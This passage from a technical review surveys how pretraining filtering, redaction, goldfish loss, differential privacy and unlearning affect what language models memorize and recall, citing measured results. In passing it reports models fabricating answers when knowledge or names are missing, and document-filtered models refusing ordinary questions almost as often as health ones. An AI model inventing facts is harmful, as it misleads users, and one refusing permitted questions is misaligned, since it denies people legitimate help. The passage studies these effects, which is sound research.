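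This kind of recognizer labels words by type, regardless of whether they are private. It marks both Abraham Lincoln and Ilse Varnholt as people, so redaction removes public history along with private details unless developers add exceptions.

To build models that would rely on supplied documents instead of memory, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced every name they could detect in the pretraining text but left numbers and dates in place. From a manual check of 50 documents, they estimated that the recognizer caught about 87% of the names. It was more likely to miss rare names, such as Varnholt, than well-known ones, such as Lincoln. That did little harm to a project aimed at common knowledge, but privacy depends more on removing the rare ones. Descriptions can also identify people without naming them, as a sentence about the 44th president's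 birthplace does for Barack Obama.

When given no reference text, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the redacted data correctly answered 3.8% of the questions on LAMA, a test of simple facts, compared with 40.3% for a matching model trained on the original data. This gap overstates how much knowledge was lost, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions, which made it impossible to answer questions such as where a particular person was born.

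When the questions came with a passage, the redacted models did slightly better than the ordinary ones (53.9% against 50.5% on one reading test, for the same pair of models). They also seemed more careful. In one test, smaller models could search Wikipedia and had to decline to answer if the evidence was insufficient. The redacted model gave unsupported answers to 13.2% of one set of questions, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model. This suggests that a model with less factual knowledge does not necessarily make up more facts, at least when developers fine-tune it for the task and give it sources. However, all of these models were small and trained on at most 20 billion tokens.

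It is less clear how redaction affects a model's knowledge of public figures. Cohen and colleagues did not test how their models would respond if a user typed Lincoln's name. Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, noted that there was little research on how redaction affects performance. They redacted fine-tuning data and prompts rather than pretraining data. Fine-tuning on redacted reviews left the accuracy of BART, a small older model, at 93.7% when judging whether reviews were favorable, but its score on questions about a passage fell from 74.9% to 57.7%. That drop occurred mainly because the passages were missing information, so it is weak evidence that the model lost knowledge. Neither experiment scored public figures separately, so the most obvious drawback of redaction remains almost unmeasured.

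Pal and colleagues found that when redaction removed names that a puzzle depended on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o pointed out that information was missing. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, tended to invent values for the missing names and reason from them. Although the names were missing from the prompt rather than from the training data, the example shows that missing information alone does not determine whether a model fabricates.

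Redaction may also expose the personal data that remain. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that removing some people's details from the training data can lead a model to memorize other people's. In their experiments, adding some people's details increased the memorization of other people's details by up to about 7.5 times.

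### Filtering out a topic

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The milder filter was identical in the main stage, but in the final stage a trained classifier checked the flagged documents and restored many of them, which lowered the share of documents removed in that stage to 4.96%.

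The filtered models scored at chance on questions about the target material when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Their multiple-choice scores also fell, but these are less informative because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original test right. The researchers found no apparent loss in general knowledge outside biology, everyday physical reasoning or text comprehension. They caution that removing so much text could change the models in ways that standard tests don't detect.

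The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology by training them on rewritten documents full of deliberate errors. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the target questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the tests.

Later experiments looked more closely at subjects close to the removed one, mostly using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. They compared this with filtering individual medical tokens, and with combining document filtering and active suppression, in which the training program adjusts the weights every 50 steps to make the model worse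 at predicting medical text. The table gives the rise in loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with a model of the same size trained on all the data.

| Method (largest models) | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering with active suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

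Filtering documents barely reduced performance in general subjects, but the loss in biology was about a third as large as the loss in medicine. The smaller models showed a similar pattern. Filtering therefore makes models less accurate about some facts that nobody meant to remove, mostly facts close to the target. Averaging results over many subjects would hide this loss.

Relative to its effect on medicine, active suppression damaged biology less than filtering alone did. It also made the removed knowledge much harder to restore. The largest model needed about 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with the unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. But a suppressed model differs from one that simply never learned medicine, because training has lowered the probability it assigns to medical text. Glarou and Jaggi measured only the loss on the right answers, so their results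 do not show what such a model would say instead.

Removing related subjects along with the target may slow relearning too little to justify losing the data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and another trained without its medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well. The first relearned biology after 325 steps of fine-tuning and the second after 350.

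### Whether filtered models admit ignorance

The main results in *Deep Ignorance* don't show whether a filtered model admits what it doesn't know. The models had not been trained as assistants, and the tests were multiple choice, with no credit for declining to answer. A score at chance level shows that the model lacks the knowledge, but not whether it would decline or make something up if it could answer freely.

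Rathi and Radford (2026) provide the best evidence in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text after filtering out either medical documents or only the medical tokens. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Rathi and Radford then used a general-purpose dataset to train these models to chat, and asked them common health questions. Another language model graded the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness.

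The token-filtered models scored 10 to 20 times lower on correctness than the unfiltered model. Document filtering had a milder effect. In the published examples, the models guess. Some answers are incoherent, such as one that calls bone cysts "a type of bacteria" and then keeps repeating the word. Others are fluent but false, such as one that presents dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. Under this report's definitions, these answers are fabrications that fill a gap.

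This is good evidence that removing knowledge from the training data does not by itself teach a model to say "I don't know". It is weaker evidence about today's assistants, which are much larger and have far more training in how to respond. Rathi and Radford also did not report how often the answers were confident falsehoods rather than nonsense. That difference matters more to users than the correctness score, because nonsense is easy to spot.

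Rathi and Radford briefly fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. If so, a filtered model could learn in the same way to say truthfully that it doesn't know something. However, the experiment taught refusals and did not test statements about what the model knows.

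The method of filtering made a large difference. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents, so its models might have the same problem. Even the token-filtered models had trouble telling one filtered subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed several subjects might therefore be able to teach a model to decline all of them, but would find it hard to teach it a different response to each.

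## Training experiments with token masking and differential privacy

Token masking and differential privacy change how a model learns from its training data, unlike deduplication, redaction and filtering, which change the data itself. In the experiments so far, masking stopped nearly all recitation with little measurable loss of knowledge, whereas differential privacy removed much of the models' factual recall.

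### How goldfish loss works

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed the best-known form of token masking. Goldfish loss is the usual average, taken over only some of the tokens:

loss = −(1 ÷ number of unmasked tokens) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here Gᵢ is 0 if token xᵢ is masked and 1 if it is not.

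The mask has to fall on the same tokens each time a passage reappears, because if it moved at random, the model would eventually train on every token. The program uses a hash function to turn the preceding 13 tokens into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. It masks the next token if the number is below 1/k, so k = 4 masks about a quarter of all tokens. Hashing fewer preceding tokens would interfere with learning common phrases. With only seven, the model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" correctly.

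Suppose a model has trained on a 50-token passage many times and gives each token a 99.9% chance. Under the standard loss, it recites the passage with a probability of 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. Now suppose goldfish loss masks 12 of the 50 tokens, and the model has to guess each of these with a 50% chance of being right:

0.999³⁸ × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.02%

This is below the 0.1% threshold at which Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized. The result depends heavily on how easily the model can guess the masked tokens. If it had a 95% chance of guessing each one, it would still recite the passage about half the time, so masking does little to protect short stretches of predictable text. Masking has a larger effect on longer passages. Hans and colleagues give an example of a 256-token passage in which a third of the tokens are masked. With the same 95% chance for each masked token, the probability of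 reciting the passage falls from 77% to 1%.

A model trained with token masking can still learn a fact if its wording varies across documents. For example, suppose Ilse Varnholt's birth date, "4 March 1951", is three tokens. If one newspaper article contains it, there is a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) that the mask hides at least one of the three. If four newspapers give the date in their own words, the preceding tokens differ, so the hash function produces a separate mask for each article. The chance that the year is hidden in all four is (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. Four reprints of one article would all have the same tokens hidden, because identical text gets an identical mask.

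A fact with a single source is therefore at some risk. A model that learned "4 March" but never trained on the year might add the wrong year, which would be a partly correct fabrication. None of the experiments below tested for this.

### Tests of goldfish loss

To force memorization, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with the standard loss and none with goldfish loss at k = 4. In a more realistic test, they trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, which included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. At k = 3 and k = 4, the models reproduced these passages little better than a control model that had never seen them. At k = 4, the first wrong token was a masked one in 81% of cases, so masking does seem to be what stops the models from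 reproducing the text.

The goldfish, standard and control models did not differ consistently on common benchmarks, except on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the control model did poorly. Training on the Wikipedia passages raised the BoolQ score as much with goldfish loss as with standard loss, which suggests that masking did not stop the models from learning from the passages. But BoolQ supplies a text with each question, so the models may have improved because they had practice with Wikipedia's style, not because they recalled facts.

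Hans and colleagues also used an automatic similarity measure to compare the models' continuations with the original text by meaning instead of wording. The goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 97% for the standard model and 5% for the control, so it had clearly learned something about the content. The measure doesn't test whether its facts were right, since a close paraphrase with a wrong date would also score well.

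A model that can't recite a text still continues it, but with invented content. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, a model trained with goldfish loss soon departed from the original and continued fluently with invented sentences about the Dursleys. This is harmless in fiction, but an invented continuation of a biography would contain false statements. Hans and colleagues did not count such errors.

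Goldfish training also uses more computation. To train on 20 billion unmasked tokens at k = 4, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens in total. When Hans and colleagues matched the number of unmasked tokens in this way, goldfish and standard models predicted new text about equally well.

A much lighter mask can also greatly reduce memorization. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) masked only 2% of tokens, chosen by a hash of the preceding 50 tokens. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, including passages from old books repeated up to 128 times. They measured recitation with Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order (not necessarily side by side) and divides its length by that of the original. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. After 128 repeats, the standard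 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Scores still tended to rise with model size and repetition, so the lighter mask did not prevent memorization completely.

This replication provides weaker evidence about knowledge than it appears to. On easy school science questions, the largest goldfish model scored slightly higher than its standard counterpart (76.9% against 76.0%), and the 3-billion-parameter one scored slightly lower (71.8% against 73.7%). On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the largest models scored 27.0% with goldfish loss and 24.5% without. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a loss of knowledge could not have shown up on this exam.

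The developers of Apertus used the same settings to train models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* reports that the larger model had a Rouge-L score of 0.188 on passages repeated 128 times and 0.178 on passages it had never seen. In this test, the model always picked the most probable token. This often made it repeat itself, and repetitive text would score low even if the model had memorized the original. The developers therefore also sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities. This made the text almost as varied as real prose, and the score stayed at about 0.18.

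Of 10,672 test passages, 22 were exceptions that scored 0.7 or more, all from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these works with different line breaks. One extra line break changes the hash for the next 50 tokens, so the mask hides different tokens in each copy, and together the copies reveal the whole passage.

On five tests of cultural and factual knowledge, the smaller Apertus assistant averaged 58.6%, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B (58.2%). The larger one averaged 61.5%, well below Llama 3.3 70B (69.6%). Masking may not explain this gap, because Apertus also excluded data from websites that had opted out and covered over 1,800 languages. Both released Apertus models used goldfish loss, the masking method, so comparing them with other companies' models can't isolate its effect.

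A model can hold a good deal of information about a text that it fails to recite. Hans and colleagues tried to identify which Wikipedia passages a model had trained on by comparing how well it predicted each passage with how far a file-compression program could shrink it. With a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unseen passages, they identified 88.5% of the training passages at k = 4, compared with 99.75% under the standard loss. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between recitation and retained information when they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each training sequence with unrelated text. Their 8-billion-parameter model could not recite what followed even after 128 repeats, but its perplexity on the true continuation (roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between) was 3.6, compared with 82 for passages it had seen once.

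### What differential privacy guarantees

Goldfish loss comes with no guarantee, but differential privacy does. Let A be a training procedure, D a training set, and D′ the same set with one example added or removed. Training involves chance, so A can produce many different models from the same data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set Y of possible models,

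Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Y] + δ

The number δ is a small allowance for failure, often far below one in a million.

Y can be any outcome, such as a model that gives Varnholt's birth date correctly. Suppose a model trained without the newspaper article would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of guessing the date (any day in about 55 years). At epsilon 2, adding the article can multiply that chance by at most e², or about 7.4, to 0.04%. At epsilon 8 the limit is 15%. At epsilon 16 the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits the chance. These are worst cases, and real leakage is usually much lower.

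Developers usually enforce the guarantee with DP-SGD, a variant of the standard training algorithm. At each step, the program calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each example, which is the direction in which the weights would have to move to change the loss on that example fastest. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, adds the gradients together and then adds random noise:

noisy sum = Σ gᵢ × min(1, C ÷ length of gᵢ) + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC

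Clipping shortens the gradients to cap how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed at all. When thousands of examples push the weights in the same direction, their effects add up and stand out from the noise, while a lone example's effect is mostly lost. More noise (a larger σ) gives a smaller epsilon.

The definition protects one example at a time. For a fact stated in k examples, we can remove them one by one and apply the inequality k times:

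Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D without the k examples) ∈ Y] + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

At epsilon 2, the limit on the probability of a correct answer about Varnholt rises from 0.04% with one article to 0.3% with two, 2% with three and 15% with four. With five, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer prevents the model from learning the date, though the model still may not learn it.

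The strength of a differential privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee, at epsilon 2, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times. For a short document sampled seven times, the guarantee weakens to epsilon 14, which allows the document's inclusion to change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to about 1.2 million.

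### Fine-tuning with differential privacy

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested whether differentially private training makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and no training data from after 2020, to write a Wikipedia article when given its title. The training set contained 20,000 random articles and 355 newer ones, 124 on AI and 231 on science. They chose overlapping AI topics so that a privately trained model could in principle learn about a subject such as DeepSeek from several articles.

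They scored the results with FactScore, in which a second language model splits each generated article into single claims and checks them against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports. For comparison, they scored the original GPT-J and a copy fine-tuned only on older articles. The last column of the table covers articles that GPT-J had probably seen in its original training but not in fine-tuning.

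| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuned on older articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 | not reported |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |

Private fine-tuning lowered accuracy on both sets of new articles. The differences were statistically significant, except in the topic-by-topic comparison for the AI articles at epsilon 16. Accuracy on older articles hardly changed, so the noise did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew.

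Five computer science graduate students also rated claims from the AI articles. The researchers picked 15 topics on which the private (epsilon 16) and non-private models both had a FactScore of at least 50%, and 15 on which both scored lower. In the higher-scoring group, the raters found 54% of the non-private model's claims supported by the real article, but only 32% of the private model's. In the lower-scoring group, the figures were 19% and 9%. Both models had broadly similar automatic scores on these topics, so FactScore may understate the harm. The raters often disagreed with it, especially about the private model.

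Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private models do not just omit what they failed to learn but "actively generate incorrect content instead". This is true, but models that were never trained on the material also generate incorrect content. At epsilon 8, GPT-J was about as accurate on the AI articles as the two versions that had not trained on them. The results fit a simpler explanation, that private training prevented most of the learning and the model wrote about AI products much as it would have without training on the articles.

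The counts of claims suggest that the share of unsupported claims rose mainly because the private models made fewer supported ones. After grouping claims with the same meaning, the researchers counted 1,992 unsupported and 1,198 supported claims about AI from the non-private model. At epsilon 8, unsupported claims barely changed, at 2,011, but supported claims fell to 1,019. On science, both counts fell.

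Some fabrications recurred across articles. When the prompt was "AlphaEvolve", the name of a Google AI system, the non-private model correctly described an AI model but got its purpose wrong. The private models described a video game, and at epsilon 8 more than one article named the same invented developer, Black Hole Interactive. Ramesh and colleagues take such repetition as a sign that private training systematically shifts the model toward false content. However, the ratio of repeated true claims to repeated false ones was nearly the same at epsilon 8 (0.34 on AI articles) as in the copy fine-tuned only on older articles (0.35), so a lack of knowledge could also explain the repetition.

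The experiment therefore shows what an uninformed model does when it has to write an article. GPT-J had not been trained as an assistant or taught to say when it did not recognize a topic. At epsilon 8 it still made about 10 claims per AI article, compared with 11 without differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues did not test training that encourages a model to express uncertainty or decline, but they acknowledge that it could reduce the problem.

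### Private training from the start

VaultGemma shows a larger loss. The first two columns of scores in the table are FactScores that Ramesh and colleagues measured. The third, from Sinha and colleagues, gives the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Parameters | Science articles | AI articles | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (epsilon 2) | 1 billion | 39.5 | 43.2 | 11.2 |
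| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 50.4 | 51.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 50.3 | 49.4 | not reported |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 39.1 | 27.7 | 6.0 |

On science articles, VaultGemma was no more accurate than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that cannot have seen the articles. On TriviaQA, VaultGemma answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3. This is more direct evidence of lost recall, because answers to short questions do not depend on how a model writes an article. The gap was smaller on a test of reasoning about social situations, where VaultGemma scored 46.2% and Gemma 3 scored 49.3%.

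None of these models is a perfect control. Gemma 3 is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data, and Gemma 2 was trained on the same data mixture but is twice the size. But every ordinary Gemma model did much better than VaultGemma, so most of the gap is probably due to private training. We don't know how large the gap would be in a model of today's usual size, because VaultGemma was the largest open model trained with differential privacy when Google released it.

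In return, VaultGemma recited none of its training text in a test by Sinha and colleagues. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and looked for the next 50 in its output, counting a match even if up to 10% of the text differed. Every earlier Gemma model had recited some training text.

### Why private models lose facts

Ramesh and colleagues looked for a mechanism in GPT-J's next-token probabilities. They counted how many of the most probable tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability. The number was higher in the private models, and higher still at the stricter setting, which means these models spread probability over more alternatives.

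The private models' distributions were also flatter on older articles, where accuracy did not fall, so a flatter distribution does not by itself make a model wrong. On those articles, the tokens they favored overlapped more with those of the non-private model (0.71 at epsilon 16, compared with 0.62 on new articles). Ramesh and colleagues infer that the right tokens stay near the top on familiar topics, while probability moves to wrong alternatives on new ones. That is plausible, but the overlap would also be lower if the private model had never learned the new material.

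They also tested the idea on the kind of simple model that Miao and Kearns used, which picks each item based only on the one before it. The facts had the form "person, food, place". Of 25,000 possible combinations, 2,000 were true, and the training set contained 200 examples. Repeating some examples ten times reduced the share of false output modestly, though not steadily. Adding noise to the counts from which the model gets its probabilities made false output rise steadily, because it gave some probability to combinations that never occurred in training. Both changes make a model miscalibrated. Under the monofact bound, a miscalibrated model can produce fewer falsehoods, but it won't necessarily do so. The second result shows how noise can create errors, although adding noise to a table of counts is very different from DP-SGD.

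The last experiment measured how often a fact has to appear before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of "Zephyria", for 15 passes through the data. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass, and they counted it as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%. Without differential privacy, a pretrained GPT-2 needed only one appearance per pass. At epsilon 30 it needed 60 appearances, and at epsilon 13 or below it learned nothing, even with 60. A GPT-2 that started from random weights needed 30 appearances at epsilon 1,311 and learned nothing at any stricter setting.

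For the pretrained model at epsilon 1,311, the paper gives the threshold as 30 appearances per pass in one sentence and 7 in another. The lower figure fits better with the "stark gap" the paper describes between the pretrained and random models. With either threshold, the noise made facts harder to learn, even though an epsilon of 1,311 adds too little noise to offer meaningful privacy protection.

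The group property also did little to help the model learn in these results. At epsilon 13, a fact that appears 60 times per pass has no formal protection, yet GPT-2 did not learn it. The exact thresholds probably do not apply to large models, because private training works best when each step combines a huge number of examples. This experiment used about 64 per step, compared with about 518,000 for VaultGemma.

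### Limiting wording and limiting influence

Goldfish loss and differential privacy differ most clearly when a text is repeated. If twelve websites reprint one article about Varnholt, goldfish loss hides the same tokens in all twelve and still prevents recitation, provided the copies are identical. However, the model gets twelve chances to learn any parts of her birth date that are not masked. The formal guarantee of differential privacy covers each copy but not the twelve together, and Hans and colleagues count the handling of repeated text as an advantage of goldfish loss. If only one website has the article, differential privacy has the advantage because it strictly limits what the model can learn about her, while goldfish loss may leave the whole date learnable.

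Goldfish loss is therefore the better choice for protecting copyrighted text, but it protects privacy poorly. Differential privacy suits private facts that appear in one place, but it can't distinguish Varnholt's birth date from a public fact with equally few sources, so it suppresses both.

This makes it hard to teach a private model when to say "I don't know". A developer who filters medical text out of the training data knows which questions the model should decline, but differential privacy removes rarely stated facts from every subject and leaves no list of them. The model would have to learn to judge its own uncertainty, and checking whether it repeats a claim may not be enough for that. At epsilon 8, 25% of GPT-J's unsupported claims about AI appeared in more than one article on the same topic, compared with 17% of its supported ones, so keeping only the repeated claims would have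 made those articles less accurate.

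## Damage to other facts when knowledge is removed after training

Developers have to choose token masking or differential privacy before training starts. If Ilse Varnholt asks a company to remove her birth date from a finished model, retraining without the newspaper article is usually too expensive, so the company has to block the answer or use unlearning. Unlearning changes weights that the model also uses for other facts, and it caused some damage to them in every experiment below. The method affects both the amount of damage and what the model outputs in place of a correct answer.

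### What unlearning methods optimize

Most methods continue training the finished model on a loss with two parts:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

Methods differ mostly in the forget loss, which pushes the model away from the forget set, here the article about Varnholt. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and a larger λ gives more weight to preserving other knowledge.

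Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. For a passage x to which the model gives the probability p(x),

forget loss = log p(x)

Training lowers this loss by making the passage less probable. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling after the model has forgotten enough. If training goes on too long, the model can start writing gibberish on every subject.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method of the same name, usually shortened to NPO, that adds a brake. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns to favor one answer over another, but uses only the unwanted answer. If r is the passage's current probability divided by its probability in the original model,

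forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

This loss can't fall below zero, which makes training more stable, according to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025). For each passage, NPO uses the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and shrinks as the passage becomes less probable. With β at 0.9, the setting in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), it drops to about 0.03 by the time the passage is a hundredth as probable as before. As β approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

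Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal states instead of its output. Let h(x) be the activations (the numbers that a layer computes while processing text x) at one chosen layer, and let u be a random direction:

total loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − original h(retain text)‖²

The first term replaces the model's internal state on forget text with a meaningless one, and the second limits changes to its states on other text. The constant c sets how far the first term moves the state, and α sets how strongly the second term limits changes.

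The remaining methods teach the model a new answer to a question q about the target:

forget loss for training on "I don't know" = −log p("I don't know" | q)

forget loss for counterfactual training = −log p(false answer | q)

Counterfactual training can also use whole passages with false details. Applied to Varnholt, it would deliberately train the model to give a fabricated birth date, such as 12 June 1948.

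Much of this research uses two benchmarks. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 1,273 on biology. RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) tests whether a model still reveals facts about 200 famous people after unlearning, using direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and prompts designed to get around the unlearning. About 11,000 other questions test unrelated knowledge. RWKU resembles Varnholt's request more closely than WMDP does, though far more documents describe those people than describe her.

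### Removing the parts that models use to recite

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed memorized text in bulk, without a list of what to remove, and then checked which other abilities suffered. This is the most direct test so far of whether models use the same mechanisms to recite passages and recall facts.

The method depends on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a particular direction. If a model has memorized a passage, a small shift in some direction will ruin the recitation, so the curvature for that passage is high in that direction. The direction differs for each memorized passage, and so few texts depend on any one of them that they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over millions of tokens. Directions that many texts rely on remain curved. The flattest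 directions in the average are therefore a good place to look for memorized text.

To find them, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B, an open model. For each weight matrix W that they studied, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back. The correlations among the gradients give a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The correlations among the activations give directions v with strengths μ in the same way. The matrix is then a sum of simple components:

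W = Σ Cᵢⱼ × uᵢvⱼᵀ, where the curvature of each component is about λᵢ × μⱼ

The researchers kept the most curved components, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the others to zero. They edited three of the model's 32 layers. Choosing those layers required some known examples of memorized text, but the edit itself did not.

For comparison, they used an existing method called BalancedSubnet, which switches off individual weights chosen to raise the loss on a list of memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. The table gives scores in percent.

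| Test | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Completing historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| The same kind of question with a source text (TriviaQA) | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
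| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

Merullo and colleagues report that, across all their tests, the curvature edit left 3–16% of the original recitation, 66–74% of arithmetic and 74–86% of recall from memory. Question answering from a supplied text stayed at 93–99% of its original level, and logical reasoning at 95–106%. TriviaQA gives the cleanest contrast because the questions are of the same kind with and without a source. The score fell by 13 points when the model had to answer from memory and by 4 points when the answer was in a supplied text.

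One arithmetic problem illustrates the damage. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, word for word, but added the three numbers up to 220 instead of 260.

The curvature edit probably harmed recall of facts because it removed something that recitation and recall both use, not because facts are more fragile than reading comprehension and any disturbance would harm them first. BalancedSubnet disturbed ordinary prediction about as much (perplexity rose from 19.0 to 23.6, compared with 22.8 for the curvature edit) but lowered the model's scores on facts from memory by only one to three points.

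The same comparison also shows that the two abilities are at least partly separate. BalancedSubnet stopped 94% of the recitation of training passages while the model kept nearly all of its facts, but it worked much less well on quotations, which were not in its list. It seems that a developer can stop a model from reciting particular passages with little loss of facts, but that removing every kind of memorized text also removes some factual knowledge. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether the model lost the facts stated in the passages it could no longer recite, which would have been a stricter test.

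On a test of 26 kinds of relation, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, accuracy hardly changed for the most common kinds but fell much more for less common ones. For companies and their chief executives, it fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking of relations by how common they are is approximate, since it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the pattern agrees with Feldman's theory that suppressing memorization reduces accuracy on rare cases. The reason for the losses is less certain, because the flat directions might contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic and recall rather than memorized answers, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge.

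### How far the damage spreads

Filtering a topic out of the training data does most of its unintended harm to neighboring subjects, which an average score can hide. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a test that measures the damage from unlearning at increasing distances. They took the topics of WMDP's biology questions and, for each topic, ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles. For influenza B virus, the first ten include influenza A. Rhinoviruses come between about 50 and 100 and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Beyond 500, the articles are mostly unrelated, such as one on a database program. A language model then wrote multiple-choice questions from each article, about 353,000 in total. The ripple effect at distance x is

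average, over topics at distance x, of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after)

Rinberg and colleagues applied this test to eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. All eight lost accuracy on topics next to the target. The drop shrank gradually with distance, but some of it was still visible past distance 50. With gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, accuracy fell more than 25% below the original model's near the target and stayed well below it at every distance. The same happened with TAR, which trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. Two methods that redirect or remove internal representations of the topic did less damage near the target and left accuracy on distant topics close to the original. In general, the methods that suppressed the target more strongly also did more harm to distant topics.

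The pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model. One method, which trains the model to imitate a version of itself that lacks the knowledge, produced almost the same curve in four families of models with up to 34 billion parameters.

Distance in this test is only approximate. When paid raters compared two articles, they agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time if one was in the top ten and the other was far away, but no more often than chance if both were distant. The ranking also drifts off topic sooner for subjects with few related articles. For example, the neighbors of Agent Orange, the herbicide, include an album with the same name.

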